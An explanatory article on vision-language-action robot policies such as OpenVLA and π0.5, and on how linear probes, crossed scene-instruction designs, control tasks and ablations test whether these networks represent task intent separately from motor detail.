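# Intent representations in vision-language-action models and what linear probes can read from them

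## What a vision-language-action model is and what its intent could mean

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes camera images, a written instruction such as "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", and usually a reading of the robot's joints, and outputs movements of the arm and gripper. Most developers start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from web data to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Roboticists call the trained model a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action based on what the cameras currently show.

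A hand-written pick-and-place routine stores the target in a variable that anyone can print. A VLA has no such variable, but something inside the network must still make the arm go to the milk and not to the ketchup next to it. The open question is whether that something is a distinct internal state or only a by-product of computing the next movement.

The training objective does not determine whether a network represents the purpose of its movements. *$\pi_{0.5}$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual objective, which is to adjust the weights $\theta$ to maximise $\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)$, the log-probability of the demonstrated actions $a$ given the observation $o_t$ and the instruction $\ell$. This measures only how well the network matches the demonstrated movement, so a network that represents "milk" and one that has only learned which movements to make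 in response to its inputs can get the same score.

### From a sentence to a movement

The milk instruction enters a VLA as text tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network turns each token into a vector of numbers. A vision encoder cuts the camera image into patches and produces a vector for each patch. All these vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers. In every layer, an attention step lets each position draw information from other positions, so the network can combine information from the patch showing a carton with information from the word "milk". A feed-forward step then transforms each position separately. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. Designs differ mostly in what happens at the end of the stack.

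*OpenVLA* (2024) has the simplest design. Its backbone, the part that processes the images and the instruction, is the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 with two vision encoders attached, and the same network also produces the actions. Each action consists of seven numbers, which *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) lists as three for the gripper's translation, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. Because a language model can only output tokens, the developers divided the usual range of each number into 256 bins and replaced the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary with those bins, so the model outputs each number as one token.

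*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes that OpenVLA receives only the current image and the instruction at each step. If the network holds an intent, it must recompute that intent at every step, several times a second. Halfway through a reach, the image also shows the gripper above one of the objects, so any classifier that can locate the gripper can identify the task.

Researchers can probe OpenVLA for intent at the instruction tokens, the image tokens or the action tokens, but different information is available at each. The transformer is causal, so each position can draw only on the positions before it. Because the image comes before the text, image tokens cannot contain anything from the instruction, and whatever a probe reads there about the task comes from the scene. The action tokens come last and can draw on everything before them, but they specify movement, so information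 about the task is most likely to be mixed with coordinates there.

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, splits the work. A vision-language backbone called PaliGemma processes images, instruction and joint readings, and a smaller transformer of 300 million parameters generates the movement. The paper on the predecessor model, *$\pi_0$* (2024), named this second set of weights the action expert. It produces an action chunk, a block of 50 consecutive commands, which at 50 commands a second covers one second of motion.

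The action expert works by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a plausible movement in small steps. During training, the developers take a demonstrated chunk $a$, draw random noise $\omega$ of the same shape, and mix the two:

$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1.$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the demonstrated movement. The expert receives the mixture and what the backbone has computed, and learns to predict the difference between noise and movement, which gives the direction in which to push the mixture. At run time it starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps in the directions it predicts. The method suits robots because several movements can be right for the same situation, such as reaching for the milk along a curve to the left or to the right, and different noise can lead to different ones. This also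 helps separate task from path, since the same images and words can yield several paths.

In π0.5, the expert attends to the backbone's activations, but the backbone does not attend to the expert. Within the backbone, image and instruction tokens attend to each other, so an image token can reflect the request for milk, which it cannot do in OpenVLA. Task and movement are not cleanly divided between the backbone and the expert, because the backbone receives the joint readings as tokens and also learned during training to predict actions in a discrete code.

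π0.5 offers one more place to look, and this one is legible. Before it moves, the full system writes a short subtask such as "pick up the plate", and Black and colleagues factor the model so that the movement depends on this text and no longer on the original request. The successor model in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) keeps the arrangement, with an action expert of 860 million parameters. A written subtask still leaves the choice of movement to the network, and whether the movement honours the text is an empirical matter.

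NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), a model for humanoid robots and single arms, also pairs a backbone with a separate movement generator. The generator is a diffusion transformer that also uses flow matching, with four steps and chunks of 16 actions. The π0.5 expert can attend to the backbone layer by layer, but the diffusion transformer in the publicly released GR00T N1 receives only the output of the backbone's twelfth layer, through cross-attention (attention from one network's positions to another's). The word "milk" can therefore affect the arm only through those output vectors. This bottleneck matters for probing because a researcher can compare what the vectors contain with what remains in the action tokens.

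*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against a division in which early layers hold the task and late layers the movement. The study examined which vocabulary entries are favoured by each of the fixed vectors that feed-forward layers add to the activations. In OpenVLA and in a version of π0 that emits discrete actions, action tokens were most common in the last layer but made up at least a few per cent of the top entries in every layer. Vectors with a recognisable meaning in ordinary language were about as common after robot training as before it. Task and movement could still occupy different directions within the same layer, and linear probes test for that kind of separation.

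### LIBERO and its one-task scenes

Much of the evidence on VLAs comes from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated tabletop benchmark built to study how a robot learns tasks one after another without forgetting. It includes 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Each task is defined exactly by a distribution of starting layouts and a goal condition that the simulator can check. For the milk instruction, the condition is In(milk, basket). This specifies no path, speed or grip, so it is a good model of what "task apart from motor detail" would mean.

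The benchmark's authors did not design it to test whether a policy obeys its instruction, and most of it cannot. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) parsed the task files of the four commonly used suites, and *LangForce* (2026) compared an ordinary VLA with one that received images and no instruction:

| Suite | How scenes and tasks pair up | Success, images only | Success, images and instruction |
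|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Ten scenes, one task each; always one item into the basket | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Spatial | Same objects and goal throughout; the layout changes with the task | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Long | Nine scenes, eight of them with a single task | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | One scene, ten tasks | 9.8% | 97.4% |

On the Object suite, which includes the milk task, the policy without instructions did slightly better than the one with them. Each target in that suite has its own set of surrounding objects, so the objects around the milk are enough to identify the task. In Spatial, the instruction has to pick out one of two identical bowls, but a policy that has seen the demonstrations can tell which one from the layout. Only Goal requires a policy to use the instruction. The problem also appears in real recordings. *LangForce* reports that on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two large real-robot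 datasets, the images-only model reached a training loss comparable to the full model's.

A policy may rely on the instruction even when the scene is enough to identify the task. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested π0.5, which was trained with instructions, on blank prompts. Success fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on Object and from 92.6% to 5.8% on Goal. The drop on Object is far larger than the images-only result would suggest. A plausible reason is that an empty instruction is itself an unfamiliar input that disrupts the policy. The policy may also use the instruction only as a label for the task. Liu and colleagues had found, with much smaller policies, that embeddings of full task descriptions worked no better than embeddings of task numbers.

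### Three tasks in one trial

Suppose every training recording of a certain table shows an arm putting the ketchup into the basket. When someone sets the table the same way, with a carton of milk in its usual place at the side, and types "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", the arm reaches for the ketchup.

This trial involves three tasks. The instructed task is the one the current instruction names, which is to put the milk in the basket. The scene-suggested task is the one paired with this scene in the training data, regardless of the current instruction, which is to put the ketchup in the basket. The executed task is the one the robot attempts, judged by its behaviour, and here it is also the ketchup task. On an ordinary benchmark trial, all three are the same. A probe that predicts "ketchup" on such trials may be using information about the words, the layout or the coming movement,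 and its accuracy will be the same in each case. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Encoded but Not in Control*, where they argue that success rates cannot distinguish a policy that follows its instruction from one that infers the task from the scene.

The remedy is a conflict trial, in which the instruction names a feasible task other than the one the scene suggests. The ketchup outcome does happen in practice. *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) reports that several policies frequently lifted the original training target when the instruction was changed or even empty. The executed task may also match neither the instructed task nor the one the scene suggests. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), many episodes with swapped instructions ended with neither task complete.

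Sometimes it is hard to say which task the arm is executing. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes the scene shortcut, in which the arm returns to the place of the scene's original task, from an instruction shortcut, in which the instruction sends the arm to where the named object stood during training. An arm under the instruction shortcut may respond to "milk" by going to where the milk used to be, so its task could be described as fetching milk or as moving to a memorised location. If someone has moved the carton, the gripper closes on another object or on nothing.

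### Intent as a functional term

Intent, in the functional sense, is the internal state that determines which task the robot executes. The word does not imply consciousness or a wish. If the state is replaced, the robot should execute a different task. If the state stays the same and the carton is moved ten centimetres, the arm should take a new path to the same carton. In the ketchup trial, a record of the word "milk" somewhere in the network is therefore not intent, because it did not determine what the robot did.

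The claim under test is that the model has an internal state that represents intent separately from motor detail, meaning the path, speed, coordinates and gripper commands the robot uses to carry out the task. If so, the state for "milk into basket" should be similar whether the carton stands left or right of the basket, even though the path changes. The state should also differ between intents when the paths are nearly the same. For example, when milk and ketchup stand side by side, the first half-second of the reach is nearly identical for both, but the internal state should already depend on which one the robot intends to pick up.

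Each half rules out a different kind of network that could appear to have an intent. A network that stores only the coordinates of its next target fails when the carton moves, because its state changes even though the task hasn't. A network that computes movement directly from pixels fails when two tasks begin with the same motion, because it has no state for the task. The images-only result on LIBERO-Object makes the second kind plausible. When every scene has a single task, a policy can score 99.6% without any variable that could be "milk" in one trial and "ketchup" in another on the same table.

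### What an arm's behaviour can reveal

Some robotics research uses "intention" for something visible from the outside. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, built INT-ACT, a suite of 50 simulated tasks that vary the objects, the wording of instructions and the clutter on the table. They count an intention as correct if the gripper comes within a small radius of the right object at any frame, and record separately whether the robot grasps that object and whether it finishes the task. They ran 24 episodes per task with three random seeds. The averages over the suite show a steep decline from one measure to the next:

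| Policy | Gripper near the right object | Right object grasped | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, trained on the test robot's data only | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| π0, fine-tuned from the released model | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base (not built on a vision-language model) | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that vision-language backbones give policies a general notion of what to do, which the policies then fail to execute. Their wording sometimes overstates their results. They describe intention scores of 80 to 100% across all categories for most of the policies built on vision-language models, but the fine-tuned π0 scores 38.9% when a riddle-like description of the object is combined with a distracting item on the table, and SpatialVLA scores 17.7% when both the object and its destination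 are new. In one case study, the instruction asked for orange juice while an orange lay nearby, and all the models frequently moved the wrong object.

In these policies, changing where an object should be placed can affect how the robot grasps it, which bears on whether task and movement can be separated. When the object stayed the same and only its destination changed, grasp success still varied by up to 40% in some cases, although the grasp should be identical. The new destination also changes the image, however, so the disturbance may have come through vision.

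The intention measure can also mislead, because a gripper that merely passes close to the carton on its way elsewhere counts as correct. In addition, the original scenes that INT-ACT was built from contain only the object to move and the place to put it, so a policy could approach the right object there without using the instruction. To guard against this in their tests of π0.5, Black and colleagues put five objects in front of the robot and placed the requested one farther away than the others, so a policy that ignored the command should pick correctly only about 20% of the time.

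Better tests of this kind establish that the words affect the choice, but not what the network represents when it makes that choice. A correct reach for the milk could come from a state that represents milk, from a memorised location that the word retrieves, or from a layout that has always gone with milk. When the arm goes to the ketchup instead, information about the request may have been lost in the early layers, or the network may still encode it clearly without using it to control the arm. Jiang and colleagues found that the information was still there: simple classifiers recovered the requested object from the activations of policies that mostly went for another one. Such a classifier, trained on a frozen policy's activations, is a linear probe. It can establish that information about the task is present, but other experiments are needed to establish that the information affects what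 the policy does.

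## How a linear probe for intent is built and checked

To build a probe, a researcher runs a policy on many trials, stores one layer's activations from each, and fits a simple classifier that predicts a task label from them. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language research, Belinkov (2021) writes the network as $f$, its activations at layer $l$ for input $x$ as $f_l(x)$, and the probe as a function $g$ that maps $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$. The probe's score depends on $f$, $g$ and the choice of trials. With robot data, the trials often make the score misleadingly high, because demonstrations repeat the same few scenes, sentences and movements.

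### Recording activations and attaching labels

The policy's weights stay frozen while the probe is trained. If fitting the probe could change them, it would also train the policy to encode the label in its activations, and a good score would show only that the network can learn the label.

Activations can come from several kinds of trial. Jiang and colleagues fixed a LIBERO-Object scene and the robot's pose, changed only the object named in the instruction, and ran one forward pass per condition. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, replayed successful demonstrations through π0.5 and recorded the activations at every timestep. Neither gives a label for the executed task, because the arm never moves in the first and follows the demonstration in the second. To get that label, the researcher has to let the policy control the robot and note which object it goes for.

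The researcher next chooses which layer and token positions to probe. Most studies fit a separate probe for each layer. In language models, the middle layers often do best. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites work on traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness in which probes worked best at layer 15 of 28. In an action expert, the activations also change from one denoising step to the next. The expert in π0.5 has 18 layers and takes ten steps, so there are 180 places to probe at each action token. If a researcher tries all of them and reports the best test score, that score is partly due to luck, so the researcher should use separate validation data to choose where to probe.

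A layer produces one vector per token, and instructions differ in length. Jiang and colleagues therefore averaged over the set $T$ of instruction tokens:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} h_i .$$

Bhardwaj and colleagues averaged over all tokens. Averaging gives every trial a vector of the same size, but it discards positions and dilutes anything that only a few tokens carry. The alternative is to classify each token separately, which suits questions about where in the image the target is.

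The researcher then standardises each coordinate $d$ of the pooled vector by subtracting its mean $\mu_d$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_d$, so that coordinates with large values do not dominate the fit. Both numbers should come from the training trials only, as in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy Can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026). Otherwise some information about the test trials leaks into the probe's inputs.

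Each vector then needs a label, and the researcher's choice of label determines which task the probe is trained to detect. When the scene is associated with ketchup but the instruction is for milk, Jiang and colleagues label the trial "milk", so their probe tests for the instructed task. The wording of a label also matters. Lee and colleagues cite a well-known example, a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" or "yours" reached 99%, because the network represented the board relative to the player about to move. A robot policy might likewise store its target as "the object on the left" rather than "milk", in which case a probe for object names would do badly even though the policy has a definite target.

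### The two usual formulas

Let $x$ be the standardised vector and $C$ the number of possible tasks. A logistic probe gives each task $c$ a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top x + b_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}\exp(w_k^\top x + b_k)} .$$

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights $W$ that minimise $-\sum_n \log P(c_n \mid x_n) + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$, where $c_n$ is the correct task for trial $n$ and the second term penalises large weights. With only two tasks, milk and ketchup, the probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary and classifies activations on one side as milk and the rest as ketchup.

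Jiang and colleagues used ridge regression instead. They wrote each label as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of the correct task and 0 everywhere else. With the $N$ training vectors as the rows of $X$ and the one-hot labels as the rows of $Y$, the probe minimises

$$\lVert XW + \mathbf{1}b^\top - Y\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2 ,$$

which is the squared error plus the penalty on large weights. Its prediction is the task with the highest score in $x^\top W + b^\top$. Because standardised training data have mean zero, the solution takes one line, $W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$, and $b$ holds the frequency of each task. The researchers chose $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 10 by five-fold cross-validation: they split the training data into five parts, fitted on four, scored on the fifth, and rotated. They measured accuracy on samples that the fitting had not used.

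For a continuous label, the probe is a single weighted sum, $w^\top x + b$. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted one to the fraction of the task remaining.

### What "linear" restricts

All these formulas use the activation only through weighted sums. A linear probe can therefore find a direction along which "milk" trials differ from "ketchup" trials, but it cannot combine two pieces of information into a third. Researchers accept this limit because a large enough classifier, given the sentence and the picture, can locate the requested carton by itself, and its success would not show whether the policy had done so.

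The hope that such directions exist rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues trace the hypothesis in its current form to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. In the classic example, subtracting the word vector for "queen" from the one for "king" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims within the hypothesis. The first, linear representation, is that a network builds its activations by adding up one direction per feature. The second, linear accessibility, is that a weighted sum of the activations can recover a feature, and this is the claim a probe tests.

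The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false, since some language models place the days of the week on a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it counts as a hypothesis. They propose fixing the model, the layer, the feature and the set of inputs, then asking whether a linear map predicts the feature to within a stated error. By this definition, "VLAs represent intent linearly" is too vague to test and would have to be narrowed to a claim like "Layer 12 of this fine-tuned π0.5 linearly represents the target object across these 60 conditions." A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is missing, since the network may store it nonlinearly.

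The restriction is most useful when the label depends on a match between words and image. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) examines world action models, robot policies that also learn to predict how a scene will change. Its probe classifies image patches from 256 scenes, each with one instruction for every candidate object. A patch that shows the milk is labeled "target" when the instruction is for milk and "non-target" when it is for ketchup.

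Suppose the network had merely stored the patch's appearance and the requested word side by side. A linear probe's score would then be a sum of two parts, $a$ for the object in the patch and $b$ for the object in the instruction. To classify all four cases correctly, it would need

$$a_{\text{milk}} + b_{\text{milk}} > 0, \quad a_{\text{ketchup}} + b_{\text{ketchup}} > 0, \quad a_{\text{milk}} + b_{\text{ketchup}} < 0, \quad a_{\text{ketchup}} + b_{\text{milk}} < 0 .$$

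Adding the first two inequalities gives a positive total, and adding the last two gives a negative one, but both are sums of the same four numbers. So no such probe exists, and a sum can get at most three of the four cases right. If a linear probe gets all four right, the network itself has already compared the word with the patch. A classifier with a hidden layer could make that comparison on its own, so the same score from it would be much weaker evidence that the network had done so.

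Some researchers reject the preference for simple probes. As Belinkov reports, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. For the instructed task, though, the amount of information is hardly in doubt, because the policy receives an instruction that names the task. It is more useful to measure how accessible that information is, and where in the network.

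### When the scene or the words give the task away

In LIBERO-Object, each of the ten scenes has only one target, so a probe that identifies only the scene scores 100%. Testing the probe on new recordings of the same ten scenes would not show that it is identifying the scene rather than the intent.

The remedy is a crossed design, in which every scene appears with several instructions. Jiang and colleagues kept the ten scenes and paired each with six targets that were present in it, which gives 60 conditions. Each of the ten objects is the target in six conditions. A probe that can read only the scene gets the same input for all six instructions, so it gives the same answer each time and is right at most once per scene, or in 10 of the 60 conditions (1/6). This bound holds whenever the test includes all six instructions for each scene, which is a good reason to hold out whole scenes rather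 than random conditions.

The table gives the scores of some idealised probes when the label is the instructed object:

| What the probe can read | Ten scenes, one target each | Ten scenes, six targets each |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it always names the same object) | 10% | 10% |
| The scene only | 100% | at most 16.7% |
| The instruction's words only | 100% | 100% |
| The executed task, in a policy that always goes for the scene's original target | 100% | 16.7% |

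Crossing scenes with instructions stops a probe from identifying the task from the scene, but it can still do so from the words. All "milk" conditions contain the same sentence, so a classifier that just looked up the word, without any neural network, would score 100%. In the last row, if a policy ignores its instructions, a probe that reads its intent perfectly scores only 16.7%, because the researcher is grading the probe against the instructed task.

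Each transformer layer adds its result to the activation it receives, which Bhardwaj and colleagues write as $z^{i+1} = z^i + f^i(z^i)$. The original vector for an instruction word such as "milk" is therefore still part of the sum at the last layer, unless some layer cancels it. For this reason, we should expect high probe accuracy at the instruction tokens even if the policy makes no use of the request. Jiang and colleagues found near-perfect accuracy for the target at these tokens, and concluded only that the policy has not lost the target's identity.

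Their probes for the scene, fitted to the same instruction tokens, are more informative about the network. Each sentence occurs in six scenes, so a probe using only the words could identify the scene at most one time in six. The scene probes reached close to 100% accuracy, which means attention had carried information about the image into the word positions.

Researchers can reduce the word shortcut by probing positions where the word is not itself an input. Action tokens work in both π0.5 and OpenVLA, but image patches work only in π0.5. Attention can still copy the word to those positions, so it is safer to use a label that the words do not determine, such as whether a patch shows the target or which task the robot executes in conflict trials.

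Crossed designs are also useful for physical quantities. Kim and colleagues trained ridge probes to read how far a drawer was open from the frozen features of OpenVLA and SmolVLA, another VLA. On ordinary trajectories, the error averaged 3.9 mm for OpenVLA and 5.6 mm for SmolVLA. They then combined six drawer positions with four robot poses in each scene, and the errors rose to about 75 mm. When only the drawer moved, the predictions changed by 15% of the true distance for OpenVLA and 18% for SmolVLA. The probes had apparently relied largely on the arm, which moves with the drawer on ordinary trajectories. Part of the increase in error may come from showing the probes unfamiliar combinations of arm and drawer. The pattern did not recur for the position of a mug, where the error was already large on ordinary trajectories.

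### Time, neighbouring frames and small samples

A probe for intent can also score well by tracking elapsed time. If a policy always puts the milk in the basket first and the ketchup second, a probe for the current target will do well if it can tell early frames from late ones. It usually can, because the arm's pose and the contents of the basket change steadily. In *Progress Probes*, Bhardwaj and colleagues use time as the label, defining progress at step $t$ of a demonstration of length $T$ as $1 - t/T$. That is reasonable for a progress monitor, but a study of intent has to rule out elapsed time as an explanation.

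Timestep matching compares only frames from the same moment in different trials. Kim and colleagues cite a study of success signals in VLAs that matches by task as well as by timestep. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a good template from work on language models. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of written reasoning recovers the right answer. Early states in the chain recover it more often than late ones. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by working out the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B (chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1). A robotics version would shuffle the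 labels "milk" and "ketchup" among frames from the same timestep.

The first frame of a trial is especially important because the arm has not moved yet, so the probe cannot identify the target from the gripper's position.

Splitting the data by frame causes a different error, because neighbouring frames are almost identical at 50 frames a second. If a random split puts frame 200 in the training set and frame 201 in the test set, the probe can use features specific to that trajectory to predict its label. It could then score well even if each trajectory had been labelled "milk" or "ketchup" at random. All frames from one trajectory must therefore go into the same set, and if the claim is about new scenes, so must all trajectories from one scene. Kim and colleagues apply the same rule to their statistics by counting each simulator initialisation as one independent unit, however many frames,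 poses or random seeds it yields.

Small samples are a problem because each activation has many dimensions, 4,096 in OpenVLA's backbone. If the activations from 60 trials are linearly independent, some linear probe will fit any labels on those trials, including random ones. Training accuracy is then uninformative, and the probe has to be judged on held-out trials. If a fifth of the 60 conditions form the test set, that is 12 trials, and one mistake lowers the measured accuracy by more than eight percentage points. Even 12 correct answers out of 12 are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true accuracy of about 78%. The penalty $\lambda$ and compressing the activations to a few dimensions both help against overfitting, but adding more independent scenes helps most.

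### Control tasks and baselines

To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave it a task with arbitrary answers. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, and probes that predicted whether a word was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. In the control task each word in the vocabulary received a random type and kept it in every sentence. A probe can only solve this by identifying the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity:

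| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Adding a hidden layer raised the probe's score by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one. This is a strong practical argument for linear probes, although the linear probe also memorised a great deal.

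In the robot design with ten scenes and six targets, the direct equivalent of this control is to give each object name a random label. With only ten names, all of which appear in training, a linear probe that can read the word learns the random labels as easily as the real ones. Both scores are 100% and selectivity is zero, which correctly indicates that word lookup is enough to explain the result. Randomising labels by trajectory instead tests whether recordings have leaked between training and test sets. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences.

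A probe can have high selectivity and still rely on the scene shortcut. Suppose ten scenes have one target each and the control shuffles labels across trials at random. A probe that has learned only which target goes with which scene would score 100% on the real labels and about 10% on the shuffled ones, a selectivity of 90 points. Control tasks measure the probe's capacity, so separating the scene from the target requires changing the data. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects to control tasks for a different reason, which is that the best solution to one is a pure memoriser, so the task hardly resembles natural language.

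The probe's accuracy is also compared with baselines. The simplest are classifiers fitted directly to the policy's inputs, such as the words of the instruction or the features of an ordinary image encoder. Another is a probe on the same architecture with random weights. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network built on ELMo's word vectors, against 97.2% and 96.6% on the two trained layers. For a fine-tuned VLA, the base model is also a natural baseline. Jiang and colleagues found the instructed target essentially perfectly decodable both before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning cannot explain that result. Earlier robot training still could, because the base models had already been trained on robot data.

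A probe that always gives the same answer can still score high accuracy if the categories are unequal in size. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, an instruction has on average about 7 patches on the target, 7 on other candidate objects and 66 on the background. A probe that always answers "not target" would be right on about 73 of 80 patches, or 91%. The study's main measure excludes the background, so the same probe would score only about 50%.

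### A ladder of tests

A probe that passes all these checks shows that the information is present and easy to read. Belinkov's central criticism is that researchers fit the probe after the network has finished training and disregard the network's own task, so the result cannot show whether the network uses what the probe found. He describes experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered a property that was never useful for the network's task during training. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between whether a network forms a representation and whether it uses it.

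For intent, the tests form a ladder in which each step supports a stronger claim:

| Test | Passing result | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | The probe predicts the task on held-out trials from familiar scenes | Scene, words or elapsed time |
| Decodable in new scenes and tasks | The probe works on layouts and tasks absent from its training data | The words of the instruction |
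| Predicts the executed task in conflict trials | The probe's answer matches what the arm does, including when the arm disobeys | A signal that accompanies the choice without causing it |
| Changes the executed task when edited | The arm carries out the other task | An edit that also transfers motor detail |

A probe can be used on new tasks only if its labels apply to them. For example, a probe that classifies patches as target or non-target can be applied to objects that weren't in its training data, while one that chooses among ten object names can't identify an eleventh object.

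The conflict trials used to check a probe should include some where the policy goes for the scene's original target and some where it goes for the requested object. If the policy goes for the original target in 45 of 50 trials and the requested object in the other five, a probe that always predicts the original target is right 90% of the time, even though it can't tell the two outcomes apart. Averaging its accuracy on each outcome (100% and 0%) gives 50%, which is a fairer figure. The best comparison uses trials with the same scene and instruction, where different starting noise led the arm to different objects.

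The simplest edit removes the direction $w$ that the probe found:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* uses projections of this kind to check its ridge probes for individual action dimensions, and Kim and colleagues cite work in which Buurmeijer and colleagues edit linearly readable features to control a VLA. Experiments on language models have had mixed results. According to Belinkov, Giulianelli and colleagues improved a model's handling of subject–verb agreement by using a probe's gradients to adjust activations. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained probes and projected out the features they found, but high probe accuracy did not necessarily mean a large drop in performance afterward.

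If projecting out one direction has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, since other directions may also carry it and later layers may recover it from the instruction. A drop in success is also ambiguous, because almost any large enough disturbance can make a robot fail. An edit of the same size in a random direction shows how much of the drop comes from general damage. The result is convincing if the arm leaves the milk and competently picks up the ketchup. To establish that the edit changed the task and not a stored path, the researcher also has to move the ketchup and check that the arm follows it to the new place.

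## What probes read from policies on ordinary tasks

Several studies have trained probes on frozen VLAs using ordinary trials rather than conflict trials, often with very high accuracy. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, probes identified the task with 100% accuracy at every layer of GR00T. On ordinary trials, a probe can get the task from the scene or the instruction, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence that the policy represents intent. The studies are more useful for showing where in a network different kinds of information become readable and how much of that information the policy appears to use.

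### Object states and action states in OpenVLA

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, wanted to connect OpenVLA to a program that reasons with symbols. They took a version fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten tasks that each involve putting a black bowl on a plate, and ran it until they had five successful episodes of each task. At every timestep, detector functions described the simulated scene as a list of true-or-false statements. The list has 224 statements about objects, such as on(bowl, plate), and 12 about the action, which cover which object the gripper has grasped and which one it should move towards.

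OpenVLA's language model has 33 sets of hidden states, one before the first transformer layer and one after each of the 32 layers. Lu and colleagues trained two linear probes on each, one for object statements and one for action statements, and kept each episode entirely in the training set or the test set. Both kinds of probe exceeded 0.90 accuracy at most layers. Accuracy was much lower only at layer 0, where attention has not yet combined any information.

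The 0.90 is hard to interpret without knowing what a constant guess would score. Lu and colleagues dropped statements that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of training frames but did not balance the rest, so a constant guess could still score high on many of them. The poor result at layer 0 is some evidence that the other probes do better than a constant guess, because even a probe with uninformative inputs could have learned to make one.

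Should-move-towards is the label closest to intent. In a successful episode, it applies to the bowl until the gripper grasps the bowl, and then to the plate. A probe can therefore detect this switch by reading whether the gripper is holding something.

### The missing order

Lu and colleagues found no pattern of early layers encoding object states and later layers encoding action states. They had expected one because the network has to combine vision and language before it can plan a movement. Such a pattern would have given researchers some reason to look for the task at a particular depth, after the network has recognised the objects and before it has computed the movement. Without it, layer depth provides no evidence in this experiment that the network represents what to do separately from how to do it.

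The result is not evidence against a separation either. Lu and colleagues attribute it to their data, in which everything except the two bowls starts in the same place and the destination never changes, so the labels were easy to decode at almost any layer. Each layer also adds to the activations it receives, so object information that appears early can remain readable through the last layer. The action labels specify which object to move towards, which is part of what the robot is doing. Testing for "how" would require labels for motor detail, such as speed or path.

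*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) moved the simulated arm and the target object independently, so the position of one gave little information about the other, and found that the two positions became readable at different depths. Within a scene, probes could read the gripper's position from the first layer. The target's position appeared on the instruction tokens and final tokens only between layers 12 and 21, and in the action expert only from layer 18. This is probably because the gripper is directly visible, while finding the target requires matching words to the image. However, the target's position changes when someone moves the milk carton, and a representation of the intent "milk into basket" should not.

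Details of the movement can become readable later still. In the baseline policy of *PAIR* (2026), probes on the action tokens predicted the coming movement better as depth increased, and reached an $R^2$ of 0.844 only at the last block. ($R^2$ is the share of variance a probe explains, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean.)

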